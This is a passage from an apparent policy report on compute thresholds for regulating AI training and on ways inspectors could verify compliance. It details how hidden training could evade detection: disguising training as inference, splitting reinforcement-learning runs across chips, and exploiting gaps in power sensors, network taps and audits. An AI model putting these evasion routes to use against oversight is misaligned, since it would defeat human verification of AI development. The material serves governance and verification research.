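The simplest extension is to count all training compute toward a single limit. This stops a developer from avoiding the limit by keeping pretraining just below it and then training the same model heavily by other means. It also avoids arguments about which stage a training run belongs to, because every FLOP counts equally at every stage.

Counting every FLOP equally is also the main weakness of this approach, since a FLOP of RL can add far more capability than a FLOP of pretraining. If the developer of the invented model cut its RL from 3 × 10^23 to 5 × 10^22 FLOP, the total would fall to 9.5 × 10^23, even with the synthetic data included, and the model would be legal. R1-Zero's fivefold gain in competition mathematics took at most about 6 × 10^22 FLOP of RL. Some preparatory work is also hard to count. Epoch AI gives the example of Kimi K2, whose developers used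 models to generate whole training environments, with tools, tasks and scoring rubrics.

Pistillo and Villalobos object instead that a sum includes every small adjustment, even fine-tuning a model to match human preferences, and that regulators could not keep track of them all. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. They would therefore count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute, whether in one run or several.

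They derive the 15 per cent from a scaling law in which loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. Measured loss varies by about 1 per cent by chance, so they treat a fall of 2 per cent as the smallest reliable improvement. A fall of that size requires 0.98^(−1/0.15), or 1.144, times the original compute, an increase of 14.4 per cent.

This calculation assumes that fine-tuning improves a model about as much per FLOP as pretraining does. The rule would not have counted any of R1-Zero's RL. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge possible exceptions in a footnote, and cite a fine-tuning method that greatly improved a model using 0.1 to 1 per cent of its pretraining compute. They also argue that their rule would burden only large organisations, because 15 per cent of a run of 10^26 FLOP costs more than $15 million. At the same price, 15 per cent of a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about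 $150,000, so the argument does not apply to a much lower limit.

### A separate cap on post-training

A regulator could instead limit post-training separately. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, included such a threshold, though crossing it would only have triggered duties. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and models made by fine-tuning one of those with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. MIRI's draft would forbid post-training above 10^23 FLOP.

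A separate cap is most useful when large models already exist. A limit on the sum would either forbid all further training of a model that is already over the limit or, if the law exempted existing models, leave that training unrestricted. A separate cap would allow small adjustments and forbid large ones.

The invented model's RL is three times MIRI's cap, so it would exceed the cap even if the developer had done very little pretraining. But RL on the scale of R1-Zero would still be legal, as would each of DeepSeek's distillations. SB 1047 had another gap, because it counted fine-tuning only if the original model was already above 10^26 operations. As Pistillo and Villalobos read the bill, a developer could have started with a model at 10^25 operations and fine-tuned it without limit.

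The main difficulty is deciding where pretraining ends. Microsoft put exercises and reasoning tasks into phi-4's pretraining data. Morrison and colleagues counted a round of fine-tuning on reasoning examples as part of Olmo 3's shared base model. If pretraining and post-training had different limits, developers would have a reason to move training from one stage to the other, or to rename it.

### Weights for each stage

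If some FLOP add more capability than others, a regulator could count them at different rates. The total would be

C = C_pretraining + w × C_RL

with further terms for fine-tuning and synthetic data. *Beyond Training* cites a broader proposal by Watson, who wants a weighted framework that includes sources of capability other than compute.

It is hard to find a value for w. Suppose that RL with 4 per cent as much compute as pretraining improves a model as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would. The regulator would then have to count each FLOP of RL as 225, since 1 + 0.04 × 225 = 10. In the invented model, RL took 37.5 per cent as much compute as pretraining, so the same weight would put its total at 85 times its pretraining compute, or about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. That is almost certainly too high, because the gains from RL on a given set of problems level off, as Khatri and colleagues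 found. A fixed weight that suits a small RL run therefore overstates the gains from a large one.

Epoch AI adds that the stages interact. The gain from reasoning training may depend on how good the base model and the reward model are, so the right weight could differ between models. Developers would also shift compute to whichever stage the regulator had underweighted.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest something similar for model expansion, in which a developer adds parameters to a trained model and then trains the larger version. They cite compute savings of 20 to 76 per cent over training a model of the same size from scratch. For expanded models they would halve the usual threshold, or cut it to a fifth to be cautious. This is easy to apply to one technique, but regulators would need a separate threshold for each compute-saving method and would have to revise it whenever the method improved.

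### Charging for the teacher

Pistillo and Villalobos propose two ways to deal with distillation and similar forms of reuse. The simpler one applies the law's duties to any student model whose teacher was above the threshold, however small the student is. The other lowers the threshold tenfold for every model made this way. The tenfold figure roughly summarizes examples in which the savings ranged from a factor of about 2 to 50.

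Both rules would cover the invented model, because its teacher's training compute is far above a limit of 10^24 FLOP and its own is more than ten times a reduced limit of 10^23. Under either rule, a regulator would not have to divide the teacher's compute among its students, but would still have to know which models a developer used and decide how much of a teacher's output makes a model its student. A rule based on the teacher's size would still cover the invented model if the teacher had written only a thousandth as much data, although the student would have learned much less.

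Pistillo and Villalobos also describe an "incognito" teacher model, which a company trains above the threshold and never releases, but uses to make smaller models that it sells. Whether a law covers the teacher depends on how the law treats internal use. The EU guidelines count a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service. That might include an incognito teacher, but the guidelines do not discuss the case.

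A rule about teacher models seems worth including in a reporting requirement, because companies usually know where their training data came from and an unnecessary report is a small burden. A ban on all student models of large teachers would be much harder to justify, because it would forbid many weak models along with a few strong ones.

### Converting inference into training

Pistillo and Villalobos would add unusually high inference compute to the training total. A regulator would estimate how much extra training would produce the same improvement and treat the threshold as crossed if the adjusted total exceeded it. Using Ruiloba Portilla's stated rate of 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for one of training, the invented model's 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP becomes

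1.1 × 10^24 × 10^(2/1.4) ≈ 3 × 10^25

The same model could count as anything from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, depending on which rate in Villalobos and Atkinson's range is used.

It also depends on what counts as unusual. Taken literally, Pistillo and Villalobos's baseline of about one token would make an ordinary chatbot trained with 10^24 FLOP count as a model of about 10^26 FLOP. A workable rule would need a baseline closer to how people normally use models, and that baseline would have to change as normal use changed.

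Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that the loophole may matter less than it seems, because high inference costs may discourage developers from using it. They also say enforcement would be difficult in mathematics and coding, where they think inference compute can replace three to four orders of magnitude of training compute. A regulator with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would then have to monitor how people used models trained with as little as 10^22 FLOP, and hundreds of models are above 10^23 FLOP.

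Ord's more basic objection is that counting inference would shift regulation from dangerous models to dangerous uses of models. The same weights could be legal for one customer and illegal for another who paid for longer reasoning. The developer also could not calculate the total before training, and one of the main reasons for basing thresholds on compute is that it can be calculated early.

### A lower threshold for reasoning models

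Ord suggests a rule that avoids measuring inference. It would cover all models above 10^26 FLOP of pretraining, and models above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, if they had been trained to benefit from long reasoning. A regulator would then be judging the model itself, and could do so before its release. Ord's own objection is that the rule is more complex and leaves fewer clear lines.

What counts as training for long reasoning is unclear. DeepSeek taught small models to reason using about 800,000 examples and no RL. Web text may also contain reasoning traces, so a model could pick up some of this ability without its developer intending it. The rule would also miss a model that answers briefly if people run it many times with a checker, which requires no special training.

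The lower threshold might soon become the only one that matters, since leading developers now routinely train their models to reason. If a treaty kept Ord's ratio of 100 to 1 and set its main limit at 10^24 FLOP, the limit for reasoning models would be 10^22 FLOP. The invented model would exceed that limit, since its pretraining alone uses 80 times as much compute. But the limit is a tenth of the compute that the European Commission considers typical for a one-billion-parameter model, so the treaty would forbid reasoning training on very small models.

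### Triggers based on capability

A law can also refer to capability directly, as the EU AI Act already does. Its legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", and the 10^25 FLOP threshold only creates a presumption that it does. A developer can rebut the presumption with evidence such as benchmark results. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

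An early draft of SB 1047 combined compute and capability. It covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Fixing the benchmark at 2024 would have allowed for later improvements in algorithms and post-training. The legislature dropped this wording from the final bill. In his veto message, Governor Newsom asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks.

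A capability trigger can cover RL, distillation and scaffolds without anyone having to work out where an ability came from. But *The Inference Gap*, a paper on inference-time compute, points out that safety tests with a fixed inference budget can miss abilities that appear only when a model reasons for longer. For the invented model, the result would depend on whether the testers also used 100 times the usual inference.

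The EU's definition would also be unsuitable for a ban because its threshold moves. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise over time. A model could therefore leave the category because its competitors improved, without becoming any less dangerous. A ban needs a fixed level, which lawmakers would have to define separately for skills such as hacking or weapons design. Any capability trigger also comes late, because evidence of a capability is available only after at least some of the training.

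### Duties on the developer

Some proposals regulate companies instead of models, an approach Goemans and colleagues call entity governance. It includes internal reporting channels, safety committees and, in stricter versions, a requirement to register or obtain permission before developing advanced AI. A company might have to do an extra review before letting a model reason for longer or releasing a new scaffold. Such duties can apply when a company improves a system without training it, which would not add to a count of training compute.

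SB 53 uses a revenue test to identify large developers, whose plans must cover the risks of using models inside the company as well as releasing them. But the law applies to a company only if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, so coverage still depends on compute.

Goemans and colleagues see three limits to this approach. It does little about open-weight models and other cases where nobody is clearly responsible, licensing can protect established companies from competition, and the duties can turn into box-ticking. The problem with open-weight models applies to the invented model, for example. Its developer would pay about $1.2 million for 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP at the price Pistillo and Villalobos use. Many organisations that regulators don't consider leading AI companies could afford that, and if they published the weights, anyone with enough chips could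 supply the extra inference. Duties on large companies are therefore a useful addition to a compute threshold, but they would not be enough to enforce a ban on their own.

### Filters and prohibitions

Many of these objections matter less when a threshold is only a filter for picking out models that deserve scrutiny, because a regulator can correct its mistakes later. Under the EU's procedures, a provider can rebut the classification of a model above the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below it. Epoch AI defends compute thresholds as filters, arguing that the figures are comparable between companies and that the most capable models will probably continue to come from the largest compute budgets.

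Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024. Adding synthetic data or a modest amount of RL to the totals would have changed the status only of models close to that threshold. A single sum over all training, combined with a power to designate other models, therefore seems to make a better filter than an elaborate formula. It would still need regular review, because Epoch AI warns that even a filter may fail to identify the leading models if counted compute accounts for less and less of their capability.

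Under a prohibition, the count decides whether a model is legal. A rule that is too strict forbids harmless models, and one that is too loose lets developers lawfully build dangerous ones. Even ordinary measurement error matters. The EU guidelines accept an estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. The invented model's true total under those guidelines is 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so an honest estimate of 9.3 × 10^23 would be within the margin. A reporting threshold can tolerate that error, but under a ban at 10^24 the estimate would make an illegal model look legal.

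A regulator could account for uncounted gains by setting the limit lower. After the adjustment for RL and inference, the hypothetical model counts as about 37 times its pretraining compute. To keep every similar system below the level that pretraining alone reaches with 10^24 FLOP, a ban would have to limit pretraining to about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. A run of that size costs about $30,000 at the same price, so the ban would cover many harmless models. A regulator unwilling to go that low would have to add records of each model's lineage and tests of its capabilities to the compute limit.

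## Checking compute use across training, fine-tuning and inference

An inspector who enforces a limit on pretraining looks for one kind of event, a run that occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. A capability-relevant limit, which is meant to bound what a system can do whichever stage the capability comes from, also requires the inspector to establish:

- which chips are changing a model's weights and which are only running models;
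- how much training compute each model has received over all its runs;
- which earlier models it started from and which teachers wrote its training data;
- how much inference compute people spend on each task.

For each of these, the inspector has to check that the operator's declaration is true and that it is complete. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem this way and describe six sources of evidence: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They consider only uses of thousands of chips for several months, and they expect that operators could evade the technical methods until research advances substantially. Post-training runs can be far smaller and shorter, so methods that suit pretraining may not suit them.

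*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI chips. Seven rely on inspectors at the site, four include monitoring devices on or beside the chips, and three include re-running declared work.

### Why reinforcement learning looks like ordinary use

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents MIRI's draft treaty, under which monitoring starts with finding out whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. The distinction is clear in pretraining, where every chip in the run helps to change the weights, but not in reinforcement learning (RL). A chip that generates a rollout performs the same operations as a chip that answers a customer, and only the weight updates look like training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from RL,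 reports that rollouts take up most of the time in RL training, consistent with the Olmo 3 measurements.

Developers often use different chips for rollouts, in which the model writes text, and for weight updates. The speed of rollouts depends mostly on how fast a chip can read its memory, while the speed of updates depends mostly on how fast it can calculate. *OrchestrRL* (2026) describes a run on 72 Nvidia H800 chips, with 32 for updates and 40 for rollouts. *RollArt* (2025) assigns updates to H800s and rollouts to H20s, which have fast memory but less computing power. The two groups of chips can be in different data centres, as in some of the tests in *StreamRL* (2025). That paper also found that training hardly suffered when rollouts came from weights one step out of date. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a reasoning model on computers in many places, using rollouts from weights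 two or more steps out of date.

An inspector who classified every chip correctly would therefore report that 40 of OrchestrRL's 72 chips were only running a model. The report would be accurate for each chip but would leave out more than half of the training run, so the inspector also has to work out which chips are part of the same run.

Frequent weight transfers are probably the most useful sign that chips are being used for reinforcement learning rather than serving customers. The chips that generate rollouts need a fresh copy of the model every update or every few updates. *AReaL-Hex* (2025) describes how these chips and the ones updating the model both pause while the new weights are broadcast. R1-Zero's run averaged one step every 69 seconds, and a customer service has no obvious reason to load new weights that often. Generating many answers to one prompt is a weaker sign, since users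 also do this to pick the best answer.

Generating text for distillation leaves no such sign, because the teacher's weights stay fixed and its answers are saved to a file, as they would be for any customer who ordered a large batch. An inspector may not recognise the purpose until someone trains on the file.

### What 10,000 chips can do in an afternoon

Consider a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips. In 8-bit precision each can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, so at 50 per cent use the cluster performs

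10,000 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 10^19 FLOP a second.

A cluster running at 10^19 FLOP per second reaches 10^23 FLOP, the cap on post-training in MIRI's draft, in about 2.8 hours. It reaches 10^22 FLOP, above which the draft requires approval and monitoring, in about 17 minutes. The table shows how long smaller groups of the same chips would take, including a group of 16, the largest that the draft allows outside monitored facilities.

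| Chips in use | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 116 days |
| 128 | 9 days | 90 days | 25 years |
| 100 (1 per cent) | 12 days | 116 days | 32 years |
| 16 | 72 days | 2 years | 198 years |

A monitor that overlooks 1 per cent of the chips can rule out a pretraining run of 10^26 FLOP, but the overlooked chips could complete a fine-tuning run of 10^23 FLOP undetected in under two weeks.

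The required accuracy follows from the same figures. If a cluster performs R FLOP a second for T seconds, an inspector can rule out a hidden run of L FLOP only if the unexplained share of its work is below

L / (R × T).

The cluster performs about 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. A limit of 10^23 FLOP is 0.03 per cent of that, so the inspector has to account for 99.97 per cent of the work. For a limit of 10^26 FLOP, accounting for about 68 per cent is enough. These figures assume the worst case, in which all the unexplained work went into one model. Monthly accounts do not relax the requirement, even though 10^23 FLOP is 0.4 per cent of a month's work, because hidden training can continue from one month to the next.

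The inspector needs a warning within 2.8 hours to stop a run on the whole cluster before it finishes. Discovery after the run may still deter a company, but by then the model exists. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that it may then be impossible to prove to other states that nobody has kept a copy.

RL is usually slower than the example suggests. At the rate implied by Olmo 3's token counts and chip-hours, 10^23 FLOP of RL would take the whole cluster about eight days, so the unexplained share could be as high as 2.3 per cent of a year's chip-hours. This makes the RL easier to notice for an inspector who counts chip-hours, but not for one who looks only for updates, because updates can take up little of a run. If Olmo's updates had run at half the chips' peak speed in 16-bit precision, they would have taken about 2,000 of the run's 96,561 chip-hours.

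### Declared workloads and partial re-running

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a register of everything its chips do. Inspectors check parts of the register, then work out whether the chip-hours still unexplained are enough for a violation. One way to check an entry is to rerun the code with the same data and starting weights, in a data centre that both sides trust, and compare the results.

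Inspectors can re-run a random sample of the work in the register. If a share q of the register is false and re-running always exposes a false entry, the chance of missing every false entry in m samples is (1 − q)^m. If an operator hid a run of 10^26 FLOP by entering false descriptions of what the chips were doing, the run would make up 32 per cent of the year's work in the example, and eight samples would give a 95 per cent chance of finding it. A run of 10^23 FLOP would need about 9,500 samples for the same chance. If each sample were an hour's work on 64 chips, re-running them all would keep about 70 chips busy for a year. A state or a large company could afford that, so computing cost is not the main obstacle.

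A reliable comparison is harder to get, especially for RL. Sampling involves random choices, and a tool used for scoring may return a different answer when rerun. The same weights can also produce different numbers. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the software company JetBrains, describes one cause. The model routes each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and the software that generates rollouts sometimes selects different sub-networks from the software that performs updates. Rollouts may also come from weights up to two steps old, so the register would need to record which version generated each token.

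RL developers already compute much of the data an inspector would want. Their training updates compare each token's current probability with its probability when the model generated it. If the developer kept the rollouts, scores and probabilities, an inspector could use those records to replay the updates, and could test a sample of the rollouts separately.

*OVIG* (2026) applies replay to post-training that a model's owner has outsourced to a company it does not trust. The declared task fixes the starting checkpoint, the data, the order of the batches, the update rule and the random numbers. After training, the company commits to the final weights and the evidence needed for a replay, which an audit committee can check. Honest runs on different hardware produce slightly different weights, so the method has to accept results within a set boundary. A treaty inspector would have a harder task,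 because the model's owner might also be trying to hide something.

Re-running a declared fine-tuning run would show how much compute it took and which examples it used. For a distilled student model, it would also show which text the model learned from, though not who wrote it. For declared inference, re-running could confirm how many tokens a request took. It can't find work that the operator left out, so another method is needed to show that the register covers every chip.

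Re-running part of a workload in a trusted data centre also exposes more secrets than any other method, because the data centre must receive the weights, data and code. Scher and Thiergart call this shared infrastructure "a tall order". Baker and colleagues add that researchers still need tests that can detect code and data designed to pass a partial re-run.

### Measuring power and current

A sensor on a power cable can detect undeclared activity without relying on the operator's software. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected that a determined state could make it difficult to classify workloads by their power use. Experiments in 2026 produced more encouraging results for single chips.

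In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open models and 25 other workloads. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, including on models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training was the optimiser update, when the chip writes new weights. The sensor therefore detects the event that matters under a limit on post-training.

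They also recorded training that they had disguised as inference. After training on other disguises, the software caught three of the four types at least 99 per cent of the time. It caught the fourth, a disguised form of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. LoRA is a light kind of fine-tuning that trains small added components and leaves the original weights unchanged. An extra rule targeting the optimiser update raised detection of this type to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

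Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded permitted work (inference and idling) and flagged anything different, so the monitor needed no examples of training. It found all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, typically after three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, though one alarm is too few to establish a rate. Inspectors could ignore brief alarms on isolated chips, because 100 chips would need 12 days to reach 10^23 FLOP.

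The method depends on what the recordings of permitted work include. When Kimpson left out idling, the monitor raised an alarm almost constantly on an idle chip, so an inspector would notice the mistake. When he mixed training into the recordings, the monitor could miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors would therefore need to control how the recordings are made and test the monitor with known training.

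Neither experiment included RL. Kimpson used a small model with 168 million parameters, and every training recording by Gargiulo and Kulp contained a complete update. In a run like R1-Zero's, most five-second recordings would contain none, so the sensor would have to record continuously. Even then, it would detect only the chips that perform updates. Distillation would look like any other fine-tuning, and the sensor would not show how many tokens went into one task. If a limit permits some training, the sensor can show that a chip is updating weights but not whether the model has used up its allowance.

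Building-level meters would be easier to install. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the regular rise and fall in power, about once a second, as thousands of chips calculate and then exchange results. In simulations, they detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five-minute observations, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. With a day of observation, they detected at least 87 per cent of runs that used the best disguise they tested. That disguise increased the compute needed to reach the same training result by 93 to 267 per cent.

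These results apply to a run that dominates a data centre's power use. To simulate a whole data centre, Kimpson and colleagues added a background of four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs, whether or not a large run was present. The detector was meant to ignore these eight runs, which together used 10 per cent of peak power. The chips that update the model in an RL run could easily be part of such a background. A fine-tuning run on all 10,000 chips would stand out more, but it could finish within 2.8 hours, long before the day of observation ended.

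A power meter could also help to measure how much computing was done, because every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that power readings put only a loose limit on the amount. On Nvidia A100 chips, an operation used between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules, depending mostly on the number format. With a power meter and a confirmed number format for the declared work, they could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the chip's capacity in that format. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a faster format. Re-running the declared work under observed conditions reduced the figure to 5.9 per cent.

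If the 5.9 per cent figure also held for the H100s in the example, hidden work could reach 10^23 FLOP in about a day and 10^26 FLOP in about 2.7 years. At its best, energy accounting could therefore help enforce a limit on large pretraining runs, but over a year its error would be nearly 400 times too large to detect 10^23 FLOP of hidden work.

Sensors expose less information than re-running the computation does, but their recordings are still sensitive. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals to recover a neural network's structure, its weights and even users' text. The probes already exist, but inspectors would still need tamper-proof housings, tests on clusters of many chips, and tests against operators who adapt to the detector.

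### Network taps and limits on links

When RL is split across separate groups of chips, weights must be transferred between them repeatedly, so monitoring the network may reveal more than monitoring the chips. If R1-Zero's run had been split this way, with one byte for each of the model's 671 billion parameters, every update would have sent about 671 gigabytes to each copy of the model that was writing rollouts. The 512 rollouts sent back would have totaled about 10 megabytes, assuming 5,000 tokens each and four bytes per token. A tap between the two groups could detect that difference without reading the weights or the text.

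Scher and Thiergart suggest using the same difference to restrict what chips can do. Inspectors would let, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly with one another but give the group only a slow connection to the outside. That connection could carry text but would be too slow for the results that chips exchange during a large training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and physical access to the site. The method requires no access to code, so it exposes few secrets.

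The limit looks like a strong barrier to large pretraining runs, since a group of 128 H100s would take 25 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. But the same group could reach 10^23 FLOP in nine days with no outside connection, and it is larger than the whole cluster in the OrchestrRL run. Link limits can keep rollouts in one group from supporting updates in another, but RL and fine-tuning could still run within a group. Limiting post-training would require much smaller groups, which would also make large models harder to run.

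The limit would be even less effective against distillation. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples came to 4.3 billion tokens, or about 17 gigabytes of text, which a connection fast enough to serve customers could carry. The limit also wouldn't restrict long reasoning, since a model can generate millions of tokens inside the group and send out a short answer.

Network taps could provide a record for later checks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that captures all data entering and leaving a data centre. It stores the time and a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal the content. If inspectors later asked about a period, the operator would have to produce data that matched the stored hashes. This could show how much text a teacher model had sent out, and it would make it hard to invent a false history.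 However, the proposal is a schematic design, and the device would not detect reasoning or training that stayed inside the data centre.

### Records kept on or beside the chip

The most direct way to learn whether a chip is changing weights is to have trusted hardware record what the chip does. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip, takes snapshots of the chip's memory and controls which other chips it can communicate with. Inspectors could compare the snapshots with the declared work. If the model's weights differed between two snapshots, someone would have trained the model or loaded another version.

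*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that such hardware could issue records of training, which analysts might use to tell whether a model had undergone RL. The records could also help establish the other facts on the list: the compute used in each fine-tuning run, which teacher model generated a student's training data, and the number of operations in a long inference job. But the hardware would still need software to interpret the data it collected. An RL rollout and an answer to a customer look alike in memory, so the records would have to track how the text was later used.

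Scher and Thiergart estimated that one version of the secure processor could be designed and tested in under two years and then added to existing chips. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about features built into the chips. They think such features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but a government would have to trust a foreign supplier or find a way to inspect its designs, and insecure chips might need replacing. No one has yet worked out how to check training methods in this way without exposing private information.

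Chips already report their temperature, power use and memory activity. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), Rahman and Tajdari used such readings to identify training. According to Gargiulo and Kulp, they averaged 98.2 per cent accuracy across twenty families of disguise, but only 42.6 per cent on the hardest case, another form of disguised LoRA. Cloud companies could start using these readings soon, and they reveal little about a model. But the operator's own software reports them, so they are better suited to supervising the operator's customers than to checking the operator itself.

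### Matching outputs to a declared model

An operator might declare one model and run another, such as a version with more training. An inspector can check this by running the declared model over a finished piece of text and comparing its internal numbers with those the operator recorded. This takes much less time than generating the text did.

During INTELLECT-2's RL training, its developers accepted rollouts from computers they did not control and used a check called TOPLOC to confirm that the declared model had produced them. They needed the check because rollouts from the wrong model would have spoiled the training updates. A treaty inspector could use a similar check to tie rollouts to a particular checkpoint and to confirm that synthetic data came from a declared teacher.

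The check must tolerate small numerical differences like those found in Mellum 2, or it would reject honest outputs. But if the tolerance is too loose, the check might accept text from a lightly fine-tuned copy, so it works best for ruling out an entirely different model. It requires access to the declared weights, or a trusted machine that holds them, and it reveals the text unless that machine also keeps the text private.

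An output check would also not show how the text was used. A customer may read an answer, and a developer may also score it and use it to update a model.

### Tying each checkpoint to its predecessor

To add up the compute used over a model's life, an inspector needs a record of its lineage, meaning the earlier models, checkpoints and teachers it came from. Each entry would contain a hash of the new weights, the hash of the previous checkpoint, the data used and the compute spent. Suppose a developer trained a base model with 8 × 10^23 FLOP, then trained it four more times with 6 × 10^22 FLOP each. Every later run is below a cap of 10^23 FLOP, but the recorded total is 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP. When a developer merges two models with the same ancestor, the record also lets the inspector count the shared pretraining only once.

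An inspector can test the link between one checkpoint and the next by re-running the declared steps from the first and checking whether the result matches the second within the allowed tolerance. This requires the developer to keep enough checkpoints. At one byte per parameter, saving R1-Zero's weights at every step would have taken about 7 million gigabytes. Saving them every 100 steps would have taken about 70,000 gigabytes, so storage is not a serious barrier for a large developer.

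Lineage records could begin sooner than most of the other methods, since hashing files is routine and a hash reveals almost nothing about the weights. They work well for declared RL and fine-tuning but less well for distillation, because they rely on the developer to say where the training text came from. A correct replay of a student model's training would succeed whether a person, a declared teacher model or an undeclared one wrote the examples. The records also have to start from some model, and one downloaded from the internet may lack a reliable history.

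Staff may know about compute use that is missing from the records. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively simple to set up, and both have precedents in other fields. Their effectiveness depends on how many people took part in a violation and how loyal those people are. A large pretraining run involves many people over several months, while a small team could fine-tune an existing model in an afternoon.

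### Counting inference for each task

Companies that sell access to models already count tokens to bill for them. An inspector could use those counts to find very long requests, and could re-run a sample of requests to check the counts. Identifying which requests belong to one task is harder. A user can spread the work over many requests, accounts or companies, and a team of agents may produce thousands of separate exchanges. To link these, the company or the inspector would have to look closely at what people were doing, which would expose users' secrets as well as the developer's.

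According to *Beyond Training*, fifteen of the twenty methods it rates for governing inference already have a commercial technical basis. None is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights inside a secure data centre and monitoring all activity there. That could work for a closed model, but not for one whose weights are already public.

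Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. He suggests that if dangerous uses of inference need a lot of computing, they may be feasible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor. But MIRI's draft leaves groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Running at only 5 per cent of their peak speed, 16 H100s could generate about 16,000 tokens a second from a model with 50 billion active parameters, or a billion tokens in about 17 hours. AISI expects a week's human work to take billions of tokens, so these chips could finish a task of that length in a few days if the model was capable of it.

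## Checking capability by testing the model

Chip records, power sensors and lineage logs can show how much compute went into a model, but not what the model can do. A capability-based limit would forbid any system with certain abilities, such as breaking into a well-defended network, and inspectors would test models for them. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that the company wants mandatory national rules based on capability. MIRI would also ideally limit capability rather than FLOP.

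### What the rule has to fix in advance

A compute limit is a single number plus a method of counting. A capability limit has to settle at least six things before anyone runs a test:

- which tasks represent the forbidden ability;
- the pass mark, meaning the score at which a model becomes illegal;
- the inference budget, in tokens, time and number of attempts;
- the scaffold that connects the model to the tasks;
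- whether testers may fine-tune the model or remove its refusals;
- when tests take place during training, and how often they are repeated after release.

A capability test has to specify how testers elicit the behaviour, how they score it, which threat they have in mind and how they sample. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) explains that the success rate testers observe always depends on these choices as well as on the model, so changing any of them can change the result even when the model stays the same.

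The tasks have to be harder than the limit, or the test cannot distinguish permitted models from forbidden ones. AISI has already had this problem with its set of narrow security tasks, the longest of which would take a person 12 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on the longest tasks nearly every time, so AISI could no longer use the set to measure how far beyond 12 hours their abilities extended.

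The pass mark can refer to a model's average success or to the best it can achieve. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that only the average requires many tasks. With few tasks, a person can step in when an agent gets stuck on a refusal or a broken website, which helps show what it can do under good conditions. A ban on dangerous systems should probably use something close to the best result, because an attacker can discard failures. For one of their measures, McFadyen and colleagues use a reasonable compromise, counting a task as within a model's reach if at least two of five attempts succeed, which excludes most lucky guesses.

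The pass mark means little unless the test also sets a token budget. AISI warns that a model with a 5 per cent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent at 50 million. If the pass mark were 20 per cent, the model would be legal when tested on the smaller budget and illegal on the larger one.

### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported one model's results on two harnesses, the software that runs a test. On the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and summarises the older part of a long game. The table gives the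 score and the total cost, to the nearest thousand dollars, at each reasoning-effort setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score (%) | Standard cost ($ thousand) | Adapter score (%) | Adapter cost ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 26 | 98.6 | 17 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 37 | 98.4 | 18 |
| High | 54.8 | 41 | 99.9 | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 48 | 98.4 | 19 |
| Low | 17.5 | 38 | 98.0 | 21 |
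| None | 35.2 | 50 | 96.7 | 23 |

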